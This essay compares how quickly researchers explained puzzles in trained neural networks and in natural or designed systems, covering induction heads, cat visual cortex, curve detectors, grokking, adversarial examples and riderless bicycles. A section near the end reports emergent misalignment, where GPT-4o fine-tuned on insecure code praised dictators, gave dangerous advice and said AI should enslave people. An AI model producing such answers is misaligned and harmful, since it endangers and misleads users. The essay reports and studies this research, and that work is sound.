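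This is strong evidence that models can learn from examples without many induction heads forming abruptly. It is weaker evidence against the stepping-stone idea, because some matching of earlier tokens survived and a little may be enough. Both models were poor at many of the tasks, and the main comparison rests on one seed, though two further runs and a model with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

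None of these accounts easily explains why, in the Pythia models, accuracy on tasks with examples begins to rise when induction heads appear, long before function-vector heads are common. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may produce the first improvement and function-vector heads the later ones.

### Where induction heads still matter

Other recent experiments support a causal role for induction heads. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave models short chunks of random tokens, with the chunks recurring in shuffled order. The same token had different successors in different chunks, so a model had to work out which chunk it was in. When the researchers ablated all the induction heads, two Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights performed at chance, and one with 3 billion became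 much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

They also found that the simple description of an induction head is incomplete. Given a text about the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco that ends "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San", a head that fits this description attends about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco". Some heads in later layers attend more to "Antonio". In one model, the researchers ablated a head that appeared only to mark each position with the previous token. An induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the right one. The ablated head had apparently also been passing on information about the wider context.

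*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise reports that removing more than three of the strongest induction heads effectively stopped a model from detecting repeated patterns. This doesn't conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's results. In all these tests the model has to continue a pattern whose tokens are already in the prompt, which is what induction heads do.

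The results in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) are harder to interpret. Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights on ordinary text and tested them on short tasks such as capitalising a word or picking an item from a list. Ablating the top induction heads in each layer reduced the scores by 23, 15 and 20 percent, while ablating random heads changed them by +17, −4 and −4 percent. The 17 percent increase shows that the smallest model's scores are noisy, but the effect in the larger two is fairly clear. Sabry and Belz also cite Crosbie and Shutova, who earlier found losses of up to about 32 percent on abstract patterns.

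Neither result overturns the revision. Sabry and Belz chose heads by their induction scores alone, so some may also have been function-vector heads, and Yin and Steinhardt say that Crosbie and Shutova's study did not control for this overlap. Models can also solve some of the tasks by copying from the prompt.

Sabry and Belz tried to strengthen induction heads by mixing short repeated sequences of random tokens into the training text. Induction activity increased, but the models did not become consistently better at learning from examples. Among the largest models, the one trained only on natural text did best on the short tasks. Ablating induction heads also hurt performance less in the models trained on repeated sequences, perhaps because more heads could do the same job. Researchers who had only counted induction heads would have expected those models to depend on them more.

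### Why training produces them

Explaining the origin of induction heads means explaining why training favours them and why they appear so suddenly. The experiment by Şahin and colleagues largely answers the first question for ordinary text. Nearly a third of tokens complete a pair that has already occurred in the same text, so a model that learns to copy can greatly reduce its error. When copying no longer reduced the error used in training, few strong induction heads developed. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and others had shown that in-context learning was more likely to emerge when a few items in the data were very common and many were rare, as words are in natural languages. According to Şahin and colleagues, Wang and Murfet (2026) could speed up, delay or prevent induction heads in a small language model by giving some tokens more weight in training.

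A simple calculation suggests an answer to the second question. The numbers are invented. Suppose copying needs three parts, with strengths a, b and c between 0 and 1: marking positions, matching the marks and copying the token. If any part is missing the circuit is useless, so let its benefit be

benefit = a × b × c

Training strengthens each part in proportion to how much strengthening it would help. For a, this is b × c, which is tiny while b and c are weak. If all three start at 0.1 and grow at this rate, they develop as follows.

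| Time | Strength of each part | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |

Seven eighths of the benefit comes in the last ninth of the time, although nothing special happens at time 8. If one part works perfectly from the start, the other two need only about 2.3 units of time instead of 9.

Aaditya Singh and others did a comparable experiment with real networks in 2024. Demidov and Goswami (2024), in *Induction*, describe how they trained small transformers to label handwritten characters from examples while holding chosen parts of the computation fixed, as if the network had already learned them. Fixing certain combinations of parts largely removed the sudden drop in error. They used these results to divide the circuit into three parts much like those in the calculation: attending to the previous token and copying it forward, matching,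 and copying the label to the output.

In 2023 Alberto Bietti and others studied an even simpler setting, artificial text in which most words followed the same odds everywhere but a few had a partner word that changed from one text to the next. A two-layer transformer learned the general odds quickly and learned to copy the partners more slowly. They argued that it learns the last step of copying first, because even a head that attends equally to the whole text picks up the right partner more often than chance, so copying whatever the head attends to improves predictions. Attending to the right place helps much only after the model has learned that step.

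Gautam Reddy, also in 2023, reduced an induction head to a model with a few adjustable numbers and traced its abrupt appearance to steps that the model learns in sequence. In 2024 Eshaan Nichani and others proved that gradient descent produces an induction head in a simplified two-layer transformer. Their artificial texts were Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before it, with odds that vary from text to text. Training changes the first layer's attention most between positions that carry the most information about each other. In a Markov chain, these are neighbouring positions, so the first layer learns to attend to the previous token.

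In other 2024 work on Markov chains, Ezra Edelman and others found intermediate stages in training. As Sabry and Belz summarise, the models first treat all tokens as equally likely, then predict the most frequent ones, and then abruptly switch to copying pairs. Siyu Chen and others proved that shallow transformers can learn a more general induction head that selects which earlier tokens to match.

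These theories explain why a circuit with several dependent parts appears late and suddenly, and they came only about two to three years after the heads were discovered. But they concern artificial text and networks with one or two layers, often with some parts simplified or fixed. Nobody has used them to derive when induction heads will appear in a large language model, or why some of its heads later turn to function vectors.

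### A different lag for each grade

By December 2021, the year Anthropic was founded, researchers knew where models copy repeated text and the basic mechanism they use. This is one of the best examples of what researchers can do with full access. Scherlis's missing quarter and the heads that choose between "Antonio" and "Francisco" show that the first description was too simple, but researchers have added to it without replacing it.

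Learning from examples in large models has taken much longer to explain. Researchers located the function-vector heads in 2023, more than three years after GPT-3, and didn't compare them properly with induction heads until 2025. They still don't agree on how those heads turn ten examples into a representation of a task. For about three years, many researchers treated the puzzle as largely solved, so anyone measuring the lag in 2023 would probably have underestimated it.

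More access would not have shortened those three years by much. Yin and Steinhardt used only public models, the oldest of which, GPT-2, had been available since 2019. They needed the idea of a function vector, which dates from 2023, and had to notice that researchers were using "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

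## Fast and slow explanations compared across engineered and natural systems

The lag for induction heads, whether counted as nineteen months or six years, doesn't by itself show whether access made a difference. Showing that requires comparing two systems that pose nearly the same puzzle but give researchers very different access. The closest pair comes from vision. Some cells in a cat's brain respond to lines at a particular angle, and some neurons in InceptionV1, the image network that contains Olah's car detector, respond to curves at a particular angle.

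### Lines in a cat's brain

Signals from the eye reach the cortex through relay cells in the thalamus. Each relay cell responds to a small round patch of the scene, some when the middle is brighter than the surround and others when it is darker. Because the patch is round, the cell responds about equally to lines at every angle. *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) described cells at the next stage, the primary visual cortex, that respond to lines at one angle and hardly at all to others. It was unclear how these cells came to prefer one angle when the relay cells supplying their input did not.

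Three years later, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) proposed an answer in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*. They recorded from 303 cells in forty anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of light on a screen, and classed 233 as "simple". Many of these simple cells responded best to a narrow slit of light, and turning the slit by 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it.

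Suppose four relay cells have patches that lie in a row, and all four excite one cortical cell, which fires only if at least three of them are active. A line along the row activates all four relay cells, so the cortical cell fires, but a line across the row activates only one, so the cortical cell doesn't fire. The numbers are invented, but this is the core of Hubel and Wiesel's proposal, which they called tentative. Checking it would have required examining a cortical cell's inputs one by one, which they thought was far beyond the techniques of the time.

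Priebe (2016) writes in *Mechanisms of Orientation Selectivity in the Primary Visual Cortex* that the proposal was first tested directly 25 years after it was made, though the earliest recordings he cites date from 1983. In the 1983 work and a larger 1995 study, researchers recorded from a relay cell and a connected cortical cell at the same time, and found that their bright and dark regions matched as the proposal requires. In 1991, others silenced the cortex with a drug and recorded from the relay fibres that end in one small region. Together, the fibres' patches formed a shape stretched along that region's preferred angle. Ferster and others then cooled the cortex to stop its cells from firing, and found that the input from the thalamus still depended on the angle. Their paper, *Orientation selectivity of thalamic input to simple cells of cat visual cortex* (1996), opens by calling the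 mechanism still controversial after more than thirty years.

The main rival account gave a large role to inhibition between cortical cells that prefer different angles. A good argument for it was that real cells stay just as selective when contrast rises. Suppose a cell fires when its input exceeds 10, and a faint line gives it 12 at the right angle and 6 at the wrong one. Doubling the contrast gives 24 and 12, so the cell should now respond at the wrong angle too. Inhibition could explain why it doesn't, by cancelling the unwanted input.

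In 2007 Finn and others measured the voltage inside 120 simple cells. Lines at the wrong angle still excited the cells, on average 43 percent as strongly as lines at the right angle, whereas inhibition of this kind should have reduced the effect to zero or below. Finn and others instead proposed an explanation based on random fluctuations in a cell's voltage, which are larger when the line is faint. These fluctuations help a faint line at the right angle make the cell fire, but they are too small to do so when a bright line is at the wrong angle.

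In 2016 Priebe reported a general consensus that a simple cell gets its preferred angle from its thalamic input. How much the rest of the cortex adds is less clear. Sompolinsky and Shapley argued in *New perspectives on the mechanisms for orientation selectivity* (1997) that thalamic input alone could not produce such sharp tuning. *Subcortical orientation biases explain orientation selectivity of visual cortical cells* (2015) gives more weight to mild angle preferences already present in the eye and thalamus. *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* (2024) calls the choice between thalamus and cortex highly oversimplified, because in its model the thalamus supplies only about a tenth of the synaptic input to the cortical layer where thalamic fibres mainly arrive.

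In mice the dispute went on longer, because many of their thalamic cells do prefer certain angles. In *Thalamic activation of the visual cortex at the single-synapse level*, Chen, Kloos and colleagues (2026) imaged individual synapses, the contacts between cells, and used light to silence the cortex to identify the inputs from the thalamus. Those inputs responded to all angles. López Lloreda (2026) reports in *‘Unbelievably beautiful’ evidence extends Nobel Prize-winning model of vision* that the inputs' patches formed an ellipse along the neuron's preferred angle in all six neurons the team mapped. The usual technique, which detects calcium, had not shown the thalamic synapses at all. The university's press release, which Neuroscience News reprinted as *How the Brain Builds Images Step-by-Step*, says the controversy is over. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who did not take part in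 the study, told López Lloreda that the picture is still incomplete.

### Curves in an image network

Researchers had seen hints of curve detectors in image networks since 2013. In mid-2018 Olah noticed that the ones in InceptionV1 form a family, with each neuron responding most strongly to curves at a different angle. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten of these neurons. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months.

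The researchers used feature visualisation on each neuron, and every picture it produced contained a curve. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. The neuron he was checking responded most strongly to the photographs he had labelled as curves, but it also responded weakly to many others. Some of these contained faint curves that he had missed, partly because he had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages. The researchers also drew artificial curves and varied their angle and curvature, as neuroscientists do. The best drawings excited a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour and brightness made little difference.

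In January 2021, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues published the mechanism in *Curve Circuits*. They had worked out from the weights how earlier neurons that detect lines and edges combine to detect curves. They then wrote the weights for replacement neurons by hand. These responded much like the originals across a range of angles and curvatures, and according to *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, the researchers spliced them into the network. Nobody can test a theory of the visual cortex this way, because nobody can replace part of a cat's brain with a handmade part.

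Several things remain unexplained. The detectors also respond slightly to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers listed several possible reasons but favoured none. They also found gaps in the range of angles the ten neurons cover. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that the study of single neurons had missed. Nobody has shown why training a network to name objects should produce curve detectors.

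### Similar ideas, faster tests

Hubel and Wiesel took about three years to get from their first report to a largely correct wiring scheme, and Olah and his colleagues took about two and a half. Access to the network seems to have made little difference to how soon researchers had the right idea, but it let them test the idea much sooner. Olah and his colleagues could check their scheme as soon as they had it, while neuroscientists waited at least two decades for the first direct test and three for the larger study.

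This allows a rough estimate of p, the share of a lag spent on experimental work. The paired recordings of 1995 came 36 years after 1959, and finding the scheme took 3 of those years. If the other 33 were all spent waiting for experiments, p is 0.92, and instant experiments would have made the explanation twelve times as fast. This probably overstates the benefit of access, because it assumes that nobody needed a new idea after 1962, and the argument about contrast shows that they did.

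The comparison also favours the network because the later researchers borrowed from the earlier ones. The later researchers already knew what a preferred angle was and how to measure it with artificial stimuli. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) notes that biologists had already found curve detectors in animals. Hubel and Wiesel also influenced the design of image networks, in which each layer combines simple features from the layer before. Without their work, Olah might have taken much longer to recognise the family.

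### Grokking and clock arithmetic

Some puzzles about trained networks have no close counterpart in biology, but they can show how much the time needed to explain a puzzle varies when researchers have equally good access to the system. Grokking was one of the fastest to be explained. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later, often abruptly, begins to get new examples right. Alethea Power and others at OpenAI presented it at a workshop in 2021 and published a fuller report in January 2022. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock. In one run, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but took about a million steps to do as well on examples it had not seen.

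Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. From the weights, they worked out that the model represents each number as an angle and adds the angles using trigonometry. Nanda published an explanation online in August 2022, and a paper with his colleagues followed in January 2023.

An ordinary clock has 12 hours, so each hour is 30 degrees. To add 8 and 7, the network would represent 8 as 240° and 7 as 210°, each by its cosine and sine, and combine them with two school formulas:

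cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or 3 o'clock, which is right because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of its distance from 90°. The right answer scores 1, but 2 and 4 score 0.87, so the network repeats the calculation with larger angles per hour to widen the gap. If it also uses 150° per hour and adds the scores, the right answer gets 2 and the best wrong answers get 1. Nanda's network used five different angles per hour.

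Nanda and his colleagues also found that this circuit grows steadily while the network still seems to be only memorising. Accuracy on new examples jumps when training removes the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit.

In June 2023 Ziqian Zhong and others found that similar networks sometimes use a second method. They called Nanda's algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza. The pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the clock face and doubles its angle. For 8 and 7 this point lies in the direction of 225°, and doubling gives 450°, which is again 90°. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other, such as 8 and 2, because the halfway point is the centre of the clock and has no direction. The network has to use other frequencies to make up for this. Which algorithm a network learns depends on details such as its width and how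 its attention works, and some networks run both at once. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and others argued that the two are versions of one more abstract procedure.

Researchers still disagree about why the delay happens. In 2023 Vikrant Varma and others at Google DeepMind proposed that a network needs larger weights to memorise more examples, but not to apply a general method to them. Training that penalises large weights would then eventually favour the general method. They correctly predicted that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if trained further on too few examples. But others have produced grokking without any penalty on large weights, so this can't be the whole explanation.

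### Two accounts of five shuffled cards

Power's team also trained networks to combine shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and the network has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as two given shuffles in a row. Mathematicians call this composition in a group.

In February 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda proposed that networks combine two shuffles by multiplying matrices, or square tables of numbers. In the simplest version, each shuffle is a table of 0s and 1s that records where every card goes. To score a possible answer, the network would multiply the tables for the two shuffles by a table that undoes the answer, then add the numbers on the diagonal. The total is the number of cards that end up where they started, which is five for the right answer and at most three for a wrong one.

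In December 2023 Dashiell Stander and others reported a different algorithm for the same problem. Suppose the second shuffle moves the third card to the top. To know which card ends up on top, you only need to know which card the first shuffle put in third place. The fact that a particular card is in third place holds for 24 of the 120 shuffles, and those 24 form what mathematicians call a coset. According to Stander's team, neurons respond to cosets, and the network combines many such facts into an answer.

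Both teams could see every weight in networks small enough to train in hours. In 2024, nearly three years after the first report, Wilson Wu and others gave the best account to that point, a fuller description that partly united the earlier two. They tested it by turning it into a proof of a given network's minimum accuracy. The proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for only 45 percent of the networks they trained on five cards, though for those it took a third of the time needed to try every pair of shuffles. They could not obtain a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

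### Pictures that fool networks

In December 2013, Christian Szegedy and others reported that they could make an image-recognition network mislabel almost any picture by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Networks with different designs or training data also mislabeled many of these altered pictures, which are called adversarial examples.

A year later Ian Goodfellow and others argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear, which means that they mostly add up many small effects. Suppose a score is the sum of 150,528 pixel values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If someone shifts every value by 0.004 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

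150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004 ≈ 6

Shifting the values in random directions instead typically changes the score by less than 0.02, because most of the effects cancel. This explains why tiny deliberate changes can fool a network when random noise can't. It explains why the same changes fool different networks only if those networks have learned similar weights.

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and others proposed that the invisible changes that make a network mislabel a picture are meaningful, at least to a network. They altered pictures so that a network mislabelled them, then gave each picture that wrong label. A altered picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures labelled ordinary photographs correctly up to 63 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The invisible patterns must therefore be real signs of cats, and different networks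 learn them because they help. But Preetum Nakkiran soon constructed adversarial examples that did not fool other networks and taught a new network nothing useful, so some adversarial examples are simply errors.

Two papers from 2025 propose another reason that neural networks can be fooled. Both start from superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap and interfere. An attacker could then slightly activate many features that each add a little support for the wrong answer. Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis found that reducing superposition in toy models made them harder to fool. In a larger image network, they showed only the reverse, that training it to resist attacks reduced superposition. Edward Stevinson and others made a related argument later that year.

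These accounts may each be partly right, but none is generally accepted in 2026, almost thirteen years after the first report. Defences are also incomplete. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and others set a record at the time of about 74 percent accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images.

Differences in access can't be why this case has taken longer to explain than the curve detectors. In Goodfellow's best-known example, InceptionV1 labelled a panda a gibbon. The curve detectors are in the same network, so researchers had the same access to the weights for both puzzles. They explained the curve detectors in under three years but still argue about the panda. One difference is that ten neurons can be responsible for detecting curves, whereas no particular part of the network seems to be responsible for mistaking a panda for a gibbon.

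### A model that turned nasty

In February 2025 Jan Betley and others trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised dictators, gave dangerous advice and said that AI should enslave people. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. On a set of selected questions, the model gave such answers about 20 percent of the time, and the original model never did. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a security class.

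They could train GPT-4o through OpenAI's commercial service but could not see its activations. OpenAI's researchers could, and in June 2025 they reported an internal cause. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model before and after the extra training, and found a few features that had become more active. The most important one responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made a normal model behave badly, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also largely reversed the effect. In the same month, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and others found a single direction in the activations of an open model that played a similar role.

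Four months is very fast, but these teams mainly located a feature that controls the behaviour. Researchers still know little about the steps by which that feature changes the model's answers.

The origin of the effect is also only partly clear. The model could have learned to write bad code and stayed polite otherwise. Turner, Soligo and others argued in July 2025 that becoming bad in general is an easier solution for training to find. The general solution reduced the error more for a given change in the weights, and they got a narrowly bad model only by penalising bad behaviour elsewhere. Their work doesn't explain why a model's earlier training links insecure code with dictators, or why some models show the effect much more strongly than others.

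### A bicycle without a rider

A machine can also take a long time to explain even when people designed every part of it. A riderless bicycle, once pushed, can roll along upright and recover from a sideways knock. Francis Whipple published equations for this in 1899, but people argued for more than a century about why it happens.

Many people credited the spinning front wheel with keeping a bicycle upright, because it acts as a gyroscope and turns into a fall. Others credited trail, the distance by which the front wheel touches the ground behind the steering axis. On most bicycles this distance is small, but it makes the wheel swing into line like a castor on a shopping trolley. In 1970 the chemist David Jones tried to build an unrideable bicycle. He cancelled the gyroscopic effect with an extra wheel that spun backwards, and found that he could still ride the bicycle easily, though it fell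 over sooner without a rider.

J. P. Meijaard and others went back to the equations in 2007. For small movements, the lean of the frame and the angle of the handlebars obey

M q″ + v C q′ + (g K + v² L) q = 0

where q stands for the two angles, q′ and q″ for how fast they change and accelerate, v for speed and g for gravity. M, C, K and L are small tables of numbers that depend on the bicycle's shape and on where its weight lies. The bicycle balances itself if every solution dies away. For the example they analyzed, this happens between about 4.3 and 6.0 metres a second, or 15 to 22 kilometres an hour. Meijaard's team checked their equations against those published over the previous century and found that several sets agreed and several didn't.

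In 2011 Kooijman, Meijaard and others built a bicycle that balanced itself even though it had no gyroscopic effect and its front wheel touched the ground slightly ahead of the steering axis. The weight of its front part was low and forward, so that part tended to fall faster than the rest and steered the bicycle into the fall. A bicycle can therefore balance itself without either of the two popular explanations, the gyroscopic effect and a front wheel that touches the ground behind the steering axis. They concluded that a self-stable bicycle must turn towards the side it leans to, but they found no simple rule for which bicycles do this.

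Anyone can measure a bicycle, alter it and push it again. Its makers knew every part, but they had not specified how the parts would keep it balanced, so they could not explain why it balanced just from knowing the parts. Experiments were easy to run throughout, and the explanation was delayed mostly because people accepted a plausible cause without testing whether a bicycle could balance without it.

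### The cases side by side

The table gives the date of each grade of explanation, or of the first serious proposal if researchers still dispute the explanation. It includes in-context learning for comparison. It omits the worm and the microprocessor because neither involved a single puzzle with a clear first report.

| Puzzle | Kind of system | Access | First report | Location | Mechanism | Origin | Still contested |
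|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-selective cells in cats | Natural | Partial | 1959 | 1959 | Proposed 1962, first tested 1983 | Partial models | How much the cortex adds |
| Curve detectors | Grown | Full | 2018 | 2018 | 2021 | None | Combing, and why they form |
| Grokking on modular addition | Grown | Full | 2021 | 2022 | 2022, second algorithm 2023 | Proposed 2023 | Cause of the delay |
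| Group composition | Grown | Full | 2022 | 2023 | Proposed 2023, revised 2024 | None | Networks the newest account doesn't fit |
| Adversarial examples | Grown | Full | 2013 | No particular part | Proposed 2014 and 2025 | Proposed 2019 | Which cause matters most |
| Emergent misalignment | Grown | Full for the developer and for open models | February 2025 | June 2025 | Partial | Proposed July 2025 | How the feature works, and why the effect spreads |
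| In-context learning | Grown | Full | 2019 | Copying 2021, learning from examples 2023 | Copying 2021 | Simplified models 2023–24 | How examples become a function vector |
| Riderless bicycle | Designed | Nearly full | 1890s | No single part (2011) | Equations 1899, checked 2007 | Not specified by the makers | Which bicycles are self-stable |

### What eight cases can show

The table gives the claim only weak support, because it contains just one natural system. That system took longer to explain than most of the networks, but if access made no difference and one natural puzzle and six network puzzles were drawn at random, the natural one would still have the longest lag one time in seven. These puzzles are also not a random sample. Grokking is famous partly because Nanda explained it so neatly, and adversarial examples are famous partly because they remain unexplained. Choosing other puzzles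 would change the comparison. For example, biologists found the mutation that let *E. coli* grow on citrate within four years of reporting the trait, which is faster than several of the networks in the table were explained.

Researchers have studied large image networks intensively only since about 2012, so no puzzle about them could yet have taken as long to explain as the one about the cat. Adversarial examples may take thirty years to explain.

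The number of people working on each puzzle also varied, and it was not related to how much access they had to the system. A few people studied the curve detectors, while dozens of laboratories worked on the visual cortex, so the longer lag for the cortex can't be due to neglect. Few scientists worked on riderless bicycles at any time in the twentieth century, and a larger field might have built the 2011 machine decades earlier. Emergent misalignment attracted several teams within weeks because it worried AI companies. Network researchers also post results online as soon as they have them, which alone shortened the lag for grokking by about five months.

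Differing standards of evidence probably distort the comparison most. Neuroscientists kept the question of the cat's cortex open after 1962 because they wanted direct evidence, and after 1995 because the scheme also had to account for contrast. If they had stopped at the first scheme that fitted the recordings, the lag would have been three years. *Curve Circuits* received much less scrutiny. When a second team closely examined the same kind of network, as with the shuffled cards, it took ten months to contradict the first account.
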